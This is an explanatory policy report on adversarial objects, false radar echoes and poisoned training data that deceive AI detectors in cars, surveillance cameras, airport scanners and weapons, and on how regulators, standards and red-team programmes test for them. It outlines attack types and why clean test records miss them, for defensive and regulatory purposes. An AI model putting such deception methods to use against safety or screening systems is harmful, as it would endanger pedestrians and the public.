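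The guidance is due for adoption in March 2027. A second phase of work, with its first meeting due on 7 December 2026, is to produce amendments by January 2029. GlobalAutoRegs lists two relevant proposals. Japan wants to consider rules for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, because investigators find it hard to trace the cause of these systems' errors. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities check how a manufacturer manages its AI, including its data and its changes to models, instead of setting AI tests for each product. Checks on data could help against poisoning, but without product tests an authority would have to trust the manufacturer's own evidence that its detector resists adversarial objects.

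The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in certain uses. EU law also makes Regulation 155 compulsory for these vehicles, so the uncertainty about roadside objects under that regulation applies to them too. Member states remain free to regulate how the vehicles operate in traffic, and a country could use that freedom to add requirements. The EU AI Act mostly leaves vehicles to the type-approval rules.

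### US federal policy and night-time braking

The United States has no federal standard for how well an automated vehicle must perceive its surroundings, and so none for how well it must resist deception. NHTSA has been working mainly to remove obstacles to new designs. It examined how 81 existing safety standards, many of which assume a human driver, apply to automated vehicles. In June 2026 it published 14 final rules removing obsolete text, as Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports.

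NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with comments open until at least July 2027. Possible chapters include safety cases, testing methods and monitoring. None of the listed titles mentions cybersecurity or deliberate deception, although a chapter on safety cases could cover both. NHTSA (2026) also asked for public comments on the draft of the new global regulation, including how it might relate to future US rules.

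Recalls may be the strongest federal power in this area. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million US vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, although no criminal was known to have done the same. NHTSA could argue that a detector anyone can defeat with a cheap object also has a safety defect, but it would first need to learn of the weakness. Companies have to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but their reports wouldn't mention deception they hadn't recognised.

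A separate US rule, federal standard 127, requires new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight by September 2029. Makers of thermal cameras have promoted them as a way to comply, but the standard sets a level of performance and leaves the choice of sensor to the carmaker. When NHTSA issued the standard in 2024, it reported that a 2023 Toyota Corolla had met all the requirements with an ordinary camera and a radar. A carmaker that can pass with those has little reason to pay for a thermal camera as well. The rule may encourage some thermal cameras in expensive models, but there is no good evidence that it is bringing them into ordinary cars.

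### Where a harmful object at the roadside falls

Engineers divide vehicle safety among several voluntary standards, which authorities and courts often treat as good practice. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken circuit. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely onto ISO/SAE 21434.

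Consider a car that fails to detect a pedestrian for one of six reasons.

| Why the car misses the pedestrian | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| A circuit in the thermal camera fails | ISO 26262 |
| On a hot evening the pedestrian is barely warmer than the road | ISO 21448 |
| An intruder alters the detector through a false software update | ISO/SAE 21434 and Regulation 155 |
| A supplier's training data contain a backdoor | Mainly Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 |
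| The pedestrian's coat happens to mislead the detector | ISO 21448 |
| Somebody designed the coat to mislead the detector | Unclear |

The last two coats could be identical. The car would then receive the same image and make the same mistake, and only the intent would differ. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO/SAE 21434 concerns the vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A safety team could therefore treat the designed coat as a security problem, while the security team treated it as a weakness in perception.

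Specialists have treated objects made to deceive a vehicle's sensors as both a cybersecurity problem and a safety problem. A report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre treats physical attacks on a vehicle's AI as a cybersecurity matter. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) relates adversarial examples to ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise when a vehicle's intended functions are inadequate, even without a fault.

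No rule clearly requires authorities to ask about deceptive objects or carmakers to account for them. Nothing in Regulation 155 or the new UN rules prevents an authority from asking, and a careful carmaker can cover such objects under either standard. Signals sent at a sensor are better covered than passive objects because Regulation 155 lists interference with sensors.

It makes sense to assess an object that deceives a detector, such as a coat, under ISO 21448, because the weakness is in the detector and would matter even if the coat had this effect by accident. That standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, and a published attack is a hazard that developers can know about. But its methods depend partly on how often a situation occurs, and no stable figure exists for an attack. ISO/SAE 21434 handles this better because it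 rates an attack's feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it needs, so engineers don't have to guess how many attackers there are.

Two other standards could help connect the work, though neither sets a minimum score for handling adversarial objects. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the safety standards to AI components and covers the data used to train them. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should address, including security, without prescribing particular tests.

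### Why a clean test record says little about attacks

Suppose a car passes a pedestrian mannequin 3,000 times and brakes correctly every time. If the passes are independent and the car fails at a constant rate,

chance of no failures = (1 − failure rate)³⁰⁰⁰

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean passes is about 5%, and at higher rates the chance is smaller. The test therefore supports a failure rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3 divided by the number of passes.

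The argument that such a test can't establish safety under attack has three premises:

1. The test limits the failure rate only for conditions like those sampled.
2. An attacker chooses the conditions.
3. The conditions an attacker would choose are rare or absent in the sample.

The statistics hold only if the sample is representative and the passes are independent. If the 3,000 passes used only eight different outfits, they are a sample of eight as far as clothing is concerned. Even if the testers drew those outfits at random from the ones people wear, eight outfits with no failures show only, at 95% confidence, that the car fails on fewer than about 31% of outfits (1 − 0.05^(1/8)).

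An attacker has less freedom than the second premise suggests. Someone wearing a patterned coat can choose the street and the hour, but not the car's speed, its software version or its other sensors. They also have to find a pattern that works, and most of the published sign attacks that researchers tried on commercial cars failed, as described earlier. The premise is roughly right for an attacker who can buy the same model of car and practise in private.

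To see why the third premise matters, suppose that one pedestrian in 100,000 wears something that always defeats the detector, and that the car never fails otherwise. A test of 3,000 random encounters would have about a 97% chance of including no such pedestrian, so the car would almost certainly pass. Its average failure rate of 0.001% would be far lower than the test could demonstrate. But an attacker who knew about the clothing would wear it every time, and the failure rate in those encounters would be 100%.

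More driving wouldn't show how well an automated fleet withstands attacks if nobody attacked it. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. Even a record that long would cover only the conditions the fleet had met.

Including attacks in the test helps, but it changes what the result means. After 3,000 passes without a failure against one patterned coat, a carmaker can make a strong claim about that coat. A claim about coats in general depends on how many designs were tested. If a red team produced 59 designs independently of one another and none worked, the carmaker can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the designs such a team would produce would work. A better team, or the same team with access to the detector's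 weights, might still succeed at its first attempt.

A clean record in ordinary driving doesn't show whether a car is easy to deceive, so it is a mistake to use ordinary mileage to answer that question in a safety case.

### How likely are attackers?

The best reply to the testing argument is that the statistics are right but the attacks may not matter. Someone who wants to cause a crash can drop a brick from a bridge, remove a stop sign or dazzle a driver with a cheap laser. These methods are easier than designing a pattern to fool an unknown detector, and they work on human drivers too. There is no well-documented case of anyone injuring a road user with an adversarial object, while ordinary perception errors have contributed to deaths.

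Real interference with robotaxis supports this reply. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise driverless taxis by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. This required no knowledge of machine learning, and the cars mostly stopped as their designers intended. The episode shows that some people do want to interfere with automated vehicles, and that they choose the simplest method available.

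A hypothetical example illustrates the case for spending on ordinary failures. Suppose a fleet encounters pedestrians 100 million times a year, and ordinary failures cause a collision in one of every million encounters, or 100 collisions a year. Suppose ten people a year also try to deceive the fleet, and half of these attempts cause a collision. Cutting ordinary failures by a tenth would prevent ten collisions, twice as many as stopping every attack.

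The result depends almost entirely on the number of attempts, though, and nobody has measured that. With 1,000 attempts a year, attacks would cause 500 collisions, five times as many as ordinary failures. Such an increase is conceivable because others can copy a design that works on one car and use it against the whole fleet, whereas attacking one car with a brick doesn't make it easier to attack others.

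Deception may also serve purposes that a brick wouldn't. A false radar echo leaves nothing on the road, so a crash can look like a malfunction. People already stage collisions for insurance money by braking suddenly in front of other drivers, and a device that made the car behind brake could serve the same fraud. Someone could also use deception to stop a particular delivery vehicle and rob it without causing a crash. These motives are plausible, but they are guesses about what criminals will find worthwhile.

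On present evidence, ordinary failures deserve most of the effort, so the work on deception can be small, but the safety case should still include it. Some measures take little effort, such as having a red team spend a few weeks with the car, and some also improve ordinary safety. For example, a detector that relies less on a few patches of brightness should cope better with unusual clothing. If a carmaker concludes that the risk is low, it can say so and give its reasons, and the authority can then ask what would change that conclusion.

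### What evidence a safety case could offer

A useful safety case would begin with a limited claim, because a general one such as "the vehicle resists adversarial attacks" is impossible to test. For example, a carmaker could claim that no wearable object made by someone who owns the same type of car but lacks its model weights raises the chance of a collision at city speeds above a stated level. An authority can check this claim and see that it doesn't cover insiders or radar transmitters.

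The next step is to trace how a deceived sensor could lead to harm. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues do this by drawing graphs whose points are errors, such as a false lidar object or a wrong predicted path, and stating the conditions under which each error leads to the next. Two experts drew each graph separately and then resolved their differences.

A carmaker could use such a graph to show where its own vehicle would stop an attack, then test that point. For example, if it argues that radar would still detect a pedestrian whom the thermal camera missed, it should measure how often both miss the same person. The graphs are qualitative, so they show where to test, but they don't measure how safe the vehicle is. They also assume separate stages for perception, prediction and planning, which makes them hard to apply to the end-to-end systems that Japan has raised.

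The tests should use the whole vehicle, at distances where it still has room to stop, and include the random-placement control. The team designing the attacks should know the defences. The safety case should report the false alarms, how many designs the team tried and how long it had, because a failed attempt by one engineer in an afternoon is weak evidence that the vehicle resists deception.

Suppliers may make such tests difficult. Britain has examined whether authorities could approve an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, which would avoid repeated assessments. Its paper lists withheld information as a possible problem. A carmaker that buys a perception system without access to its weights can run only black-box tests, so the supplier would have to run the other tests and show the results to the authority.

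Evidence from the road can then test the assumptions. Regulation 155 already requires carmakers to monitor vehicles for attacks and report at least once a year. The new rules add a recorder for safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Near misses may be more informative than crashes because there are more of them. In October 2026, the European Commission presented an analysis that used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, with an AUC of 0.883.

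Measures like this could reveal phantom objects, because the car would brake hard with nothing in front of it. They are less likely to reveal a hidden pedestrian whom the car narrowly passed, because the car may have logged the road as empty. A carmaker could look for these cases by running a slower, more capable model over stored recordings and checking for people the car missed.

Finally, the carmaker should state in the safety case what it will do when somebody publishes a working attack. It could commit to testing the attack within a set number of days and, if the attack succeeds, restricting the vehicle until an update is ready, such as by lowering its top speed at night. A regulator can later verify whether the carmaker kept this commitment, but it cannot verify a claim about attacks that nobody has invented yet.

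## What approval of surveillance, screening and military systems requires

Surveillance and screening systems are used to find people trying to avoid detection, whereas most people have no reason to hide from a car. It is therefore much harder to argue that attempts to deceive these systems will be too rare to matter. Intruders may still not use adversarial patterns, since someone who wants to get past a fence camera can also wait for fog or bribe a guard.

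These systems also allow more time for a decision than a car's braking system, which may have to respond within a second. A guard can study an alarm for half a minute, and an airport officer can open a bag. The systems can therefore use a lower confidence threshold and tolerate more false alarms.

No single approval regime covers surveillance, screening and military systems. Government laboratories test airport scanners, and defence ministries approve weapons. A company can usually buy a thermal camera with a trained detector for its warehouse without needing approval.

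### Adversarial examples in the EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to resist outsiders who try to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the supplier must take measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples, which the Act defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

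A coat designed to mislead a thermal detector fits that definition, even though its wearer touches no electronics. The AI Act is therefore clearer about deceptive objects than the UN's cybersecurity rule for vehicles. The Act also covers a coat that misleads the detector by accident, because another paragraph of Article 15 requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies in the system's environment. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) distinguishes this natural robustness from robustness against an adversary, and identifies shortcomings in how the Act handles both.

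Article 15 sets no pass mark. It requires protection to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the supplier has tested. A buyer could use this to ask for the miss rate under attack, but would still need to check whether the supplier tested real objects or only altered stored images.

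### Which detectors count as high-risk

Whether a thermal detector counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on its use. The high-risk uses in *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) include detecting people for border control and protecting the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on how to apply the list. The draft is not binding, and the final version is due by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

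| Use of the detector | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| A tower alerts a border patrol to people approaching | Yes |
| A scanner finds people hidden in vehicles at a border | Yes |
| A camera at sea only helps rescuers find people in distress | No |
| Cameras and radar protect the perimeter of electricity infrastructure | Yes |
| A patrol robot in a heating plant only detects problems | No |
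| A thermal camera warns of trespassers on a railway | Not as a biometric system |
| A thermal camera watches a warehouse fence | No category seems to fit |

The border examples come from the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page. The Commission explains that the railway camera falls outside the biometrics category because it detects that somebody is present without identifying them. This exclusion makes sense for privacy, the category's main concern, but has no bearing on how easily someone could fool the camera.

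The electricity and heating examples are harder to reconcile. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes the patrol robot because it can only detect things, not intervene, but many perimeter cameras can't intervene either. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the perimeter example concerns electricity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a July 2026 amendment, may make such cases depend more on how suppliers describe their products. Under its preamble, an AI system has a safety function if the supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A supplier might therefore try to avoid the high-risk rules by describing its product as a convenience for guards. The Act limits this by counting sales material as evidence of the supplier's intent.

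Even a high-risk detector rarely needs an outside body to check the supplier's claims before sale. Under the amended Act, the only Annex III systems that outside assessors can be approved to examine are biometric ones. The supplier of a border tower assesses its own product, though national authorities can investigate later.

The Act also exempts AI systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page. A thermal drone sold to both an army and a police force would therefore not be exempt when the police use it. But Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security. A government and its critics could disagree about which one a border tower serves.

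### Delayed dates and unfinished standards

None of the Article 15 duties apply yet. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A privately owned power station could therefore start using a perimeter system before December 2027 that never has to meet Article 15, unless its design changes significantly.

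The European Union gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A supplier that follows a standard officially recognised under the Act is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The first recognised standard, announced in October 2026, concerns quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

The standard for Article 15's cybersecurity rules, *prEN 18282* (2026) from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is still a draft. It covers the right topics, including adversarial testing, resistance to poisoning, red-team testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. But its chapter on testing is only about four pages long and has to cover every kind of AI system, so it's unlikely to give detailed tests for thermal cameras or radar. Suppliers will probably have to choose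 their own.

The public could comment on the draft standard, prEN 18282, until 15 July, according to the German standards body DIN (2026), which sells copies from €149.80. In 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up delayed AI standards by skipping the final vote when the earlier consultation is positive and leaving comments for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, a serious objection from a sensor specialist might not affect the first edition. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced that she had asked the Commission for more openness about how EU AI standards are written (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

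### Government tests of video analytics

Governments also test surveillance software before recommending it for protected sites. The best-documented public example is i-LIDS, a library of test footage that Britain's Home Office began releasing in the 2000s. In one scenario, actors approached a fence in different ways, including crawling and rolling, and the footage also included common causes of false alarms, such as animals and bad weather. The government gave developers some of the footage for training but withheld the final test footage.

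The score combined recall, the share of real intrusions that raised an alarm, with precision, the share of alarms that were real:

score = (α + 1) × recall × precision ÷ (recall + α × precision)

A larger α gives more weight to recall. Suppose product A catches 99% of intruders but only 60% of its alarms are real, while product B catches 85% of intruders and 98% of its alarms are real. With α = 1, B scores 0.91 and A scores 0.75. With α = 10, A scores 0.93 and B scores 0.86. A site with guards to spare should prefer A, which also has more room to lose recall to an attack.

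Keeping the test footage secret stops developers from fitting their software to it. But recorded footage can't include clothing designed to defeat the product under test, because it was filmed before the product existed. A tester would need to design clothing for that product and film new footage, or at least try several published designs.

Britain's National Protective Security Authority evaluates equipment for sensitive sites and lists products that pass. Most of its detailed test material is restricted, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests include adversarial clothing or false radar echoes.

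### Airport scanners

Airport screening has a much stricter approval process. In the EU, new security scanners and explosive detection systems need an official marking, the EU Stamp, based on tests coordinated by the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC). ECAC publishes lists of equipment that meets its standards. It also evaluates software that automatically searches X-ray images for weapons. The detailed detection requirements and the detection rates are secret.

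The AI Act affects this process only indirectly. According to the European Commission's *Article 102* page, officials who write detailed rules on approving AI-based security equipment must take the high-risk requirements "into account". This duty has applied since 27 July 2026, well before most of the high-risk rules, but it doesn't bind the scanner's manufacturer. If the resulting test requirements are secret, the public won't know what effect the duty had.

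In the United States, a Department of Homeland Security laboratory tests equipment against secret detection standards set by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which then runs its own trials. In 2017, the department offered $1.5 million in prizes for software trained to find hidden objects in body scans. Entrants had to estimate the chance of an object in each of 17 body zones. The volunteers in the scans had been scanned before the entrants built their models, so no volunteer could have been trying to fool those particular models.

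Even when a secret approval process works well, outsiders may be unable to check it. In July 2024, for example, the European Commission restored the 100-millilitre limit on liquids at airports that had installed approved scanners able to screen larger bottles. It described the cause as a technical issue and gave few details. Regulators evidently found a problem and acted on it, but passengers and researchers couldn't judge how serious it was.

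There is also evidence that secret testing can miss adaptive attackers. For an independent study published in 2014, Keaton Mowery, Eric Wustrow and colleagues bought a second-hand Rapiscan Secure 1000, an X-ray body scanner that US airports used until 2013. They found that it could detect weapons on people who didn't know how it worked, but gave weak protection against attackers who did. The scanner didn't use a neural network, so this was a measurement failure. The study is still unusually strong evidence because the researchers tested the actual product.

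The evidence about trained models in screening is less direct. *X-Adv*, a 2023 study by Aishan Liu and colleagues, showed that an object placed in luggage could make publicly available X-ray detectors miss prohibited items, including in images from a real X-ray machine. The detectors were research models, not approved products. The millimetre-wave study by Dorje and colleagues, described earlier, combined its signals in software. Neither study establishes whether current airport scanners are vulnerable.

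Systems also have to keep meeting requirements after approval. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that the TSA did not routinely check whether installed screening machines still met detection requirements, and that some older machines removed for testing did not meet them. A trained model that passed in 2026 may also fail against an attack published in 2027, even if the machine has not changed.

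### Weapons that select their own targets

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, sets the clearest requirement on deception of any regime discussed here. It requires enough testing to give confidence that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must consider possible adversary actions, and software changes require further testing.

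A heat decoy or a false radar echo is plainly a countermeasure. A pattern that makes a neural network mistake a vehicle for something else is also one if an opponent could realistically produce it. Someone must decide what counts as realistic, but there is little public evidence to help testers. For SAR recognition, no flight test has been published.

Some weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Exceptions include certain supervised defences against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms. A surveillance drone whose detector shows a pilot where to aim could therefore be exempt from its testing requirements, although other Pentagon test rules would apply.

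A 2024 Pentagon manual covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, in which testers try equipment under realistic conditions that include an opponent. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing to fewer than 50 people, about half its previous size, which leaves fewer staff to enforce written requirements. Outsiders can't tell whether the cut has weakened tests against deception, because most results are classified.

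### What GARD and SABER set out to do

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes on the deception of AI systems. It announced the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019 to develop defences that work against many kinds of attack instead of one at a time.

GARD's teams released Armory, software for testing attacks and defences under the same conditions, and expanded IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. They also released APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. Most of the work used ordinary images, but one Armory test used satellite scenes that combined optical and radar data. These tools make it easier to repeat another group's test, which would help with the inconsistent success rates described earlier, but they do not guarantee robustness.

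DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) program aims to build a red team that can assess AI-enabled ground and air systems in operational conditions, according to its solicitation, *HR001125S0009 SABER*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence* reported DARPA's view in early 2025 that there was no known way to do this for deployed military systems.

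Attacks on battlefield AI include data poisoning, physical patches and model theft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025). DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds tampering with the computer that runs the model. According to the FAQ, the programme covers only models that classify or detect things, which excludes chatbots but includes most of the detectors discussed here.

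DARPA also acknowledges that most published attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, and that the findings may not carry over to military operations. SABER could provide evidence on whether they do, but as of early December 2026, DARPA doesn't appear to have published results from SABER's exercises. It has good reason to keep the most useful results secret, because adversaries could use a public list of patterns that fool American drones.

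### Does human review help?

The usual reassurance is that a person checks the machine's output. Whether this helps depends on what the person gets to see. If a guard only reviews alarms,

chance of catching an intruder = chance of an alarm × chance that the guard believes it

Suppose a thermal detector normally catches 93% of intruders and the guard correctly confirms 90% of real alarms, so the site catches 84% of intruders. If intruders wear clothing that reduces the detector's catch rate to 20%, the site catches 18%, and even perfect review of alarms would raise that only to 20%. If the guard also watches the live picture and would independently notice half of all intruders, the site catches 59% despite the clothing.

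Noticing half may be optimistic, though, because watching for rare events is difficult. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, which is still much more often than intruders appear at most fences.

As a partial remedy, airports use software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images, so screeners regularly have something to find and supervisors can measure how often they find it. A surveillance site could insert recorded intruders into its video in the same way to test whether its guards provide a second chance of detection.

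People are much less useful when they can't interpret the sensor data themselves. A guard at a radar display usually sees a dot and a label generated by software, so a false echo that fools the software will look real to the guard too. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. Nobody had deceived the system, but the operators had about a minute to decide and lacked a full communications link that might have shown them the mistake.

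Human review therefore helps most when the reviewer can get information from another source. An airport officer who searches a passenger by hand doesn't depend on the scanner's image. A guard can turn on a floodlight, send a patrol or look at an ordinary camera. But these checks usually start only after an alarm, so operators concerned about deception should also do some at random.

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Even when a person does, a well-made decoy can deceive both the person and the weapon.

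### Does publishing attacks help defenders?

Researchers who publish attacks argue that evaders will find weaknesses anyway, and that manufacturers seldom fix problems nobody has demonstrated. Publication also allowed the rival retests of infrared patches described earlier. Without those retests, buyers would have had to rely on claims from people with an interest in exaggerating or downplaying the threat.

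The argument comes from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a software update. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that it may not carry over well to AI, because some weaknesses have no good fix. This is a problem for surveillance because adversarial training has the drawbacks described earlier and many cameras run the same software for years. If the fix is new hardware, an evader could use a published attack long before most sites replace their equipment.

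Defenders need to learn from a paper that a weakness exists, how large it is and how to test for it, while evaders need a design that works. Mowery and colleagues told the manufacturer and the government of their findings before publication and left out some details of the attacks, but published enough to show that the scanner had a serious weakness. Dorje and colleagues released their code and data, which helps others check the results but also gives attackers a starting point.

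Nobody has publicly documented an intruder using a published adversarial pattern against a working thermal or radar system. This is weak evidence that publication is harmless, since a successful intruder might leave no trace. The benefits of publication are easier to see. Publishing the test method and miss rates, while withholding any ready-made design until affected suppliers have had time to respond, seems better than full disclosure or silence. Researchers should withhold the design for longer when the fix requires new hardware.

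### Evasion as a protection of privacy

People other than intruders also want to hide from sensors. In 2013, the artist Adam Harvey introduced clothing meant to reduce the heat visible to cameras on drones. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum argue in *Obfuscation* (2015) that people with little power can justifiably mislead systems that collect data about them when they have no practical way to refuse. A protester can't opt out of surveillance by a police drone, and someone in a flat may not know that a neighbour's Wi-Fi equipment can register their breathing.

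The US Supreme Court accepted part of this argument for thermal imaging in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), ruling five to four that police generally need a warrant to scan a home with a thermal camera. A warrant requirement doesn't stop a private company or a criminal from doing the same. Defenders of evasion think people should be able to protect themselves without relying on others to follow the law.

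The public safety counterargument is that clothing which hides a protester from a thermal detector also hides a burglar. Elected governments have decided that airports, prisons and power stations need protection, and people who think the surveillance goes too far can try to change the law. A camera also intrudes less on privacy when it only detects that someone is present and can't identify them.

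The reply is convincing for airport checkpoints and the perimeter of a power station, where a person has no right to pass unseen. It is much less convincing for public streets and private homes, particularly if the sensor is hidden or the government watching is undemocratic. At a border, even anonymous detection can have serious consequences for the person detected, which is presumably why the Commission's draft treats detection there as high-risk.

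A law could reflect this difference by punishing the use of deceptive clothing to enter a protected site, without banning the clothing itself. But privacy clothing that misleads thermal detectors might also make its wearer harder for an automated car to detect at night. Sellers should test for this and warn buyers.
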